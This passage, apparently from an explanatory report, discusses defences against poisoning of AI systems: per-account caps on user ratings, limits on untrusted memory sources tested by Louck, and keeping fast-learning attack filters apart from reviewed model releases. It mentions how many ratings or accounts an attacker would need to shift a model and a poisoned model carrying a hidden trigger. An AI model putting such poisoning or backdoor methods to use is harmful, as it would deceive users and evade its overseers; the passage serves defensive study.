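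Hillel and colleagues' results suggest that each user's ratings should be capped at a fixed number rather than a percentage. If a company collects a million ratings and caps each account at 0.1% of them, one account can still submit 1,000, ten times the 100 that shifted the model in their experiment. With a limit of five per account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 100. The experiment did not test such a limit, which would do little against an attacker with thousands of accounts. Limits based on the source of a memory have better support because Louck tested one against attackers who knew about it, though only on Louck's own benchmark.

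A company can also let fast updates change what a system detects while keeping fixed the goals and limits that guide the model. A filter that detects attacks could learn from new ones within hours, while the model itself would change only in reviewed releases. An attacker who poisoned the filter could cause false alarms or hide some attacks, but the company could restore an older copy once it noticed. A poisoned model might behave normally for months until somebody used a hidden trigger. The case for this separation in model training is still an inference. Louck's rule applies a similar idea to memory by letting an untrusted note appear in an agent's answers but not authorize the agent to act.
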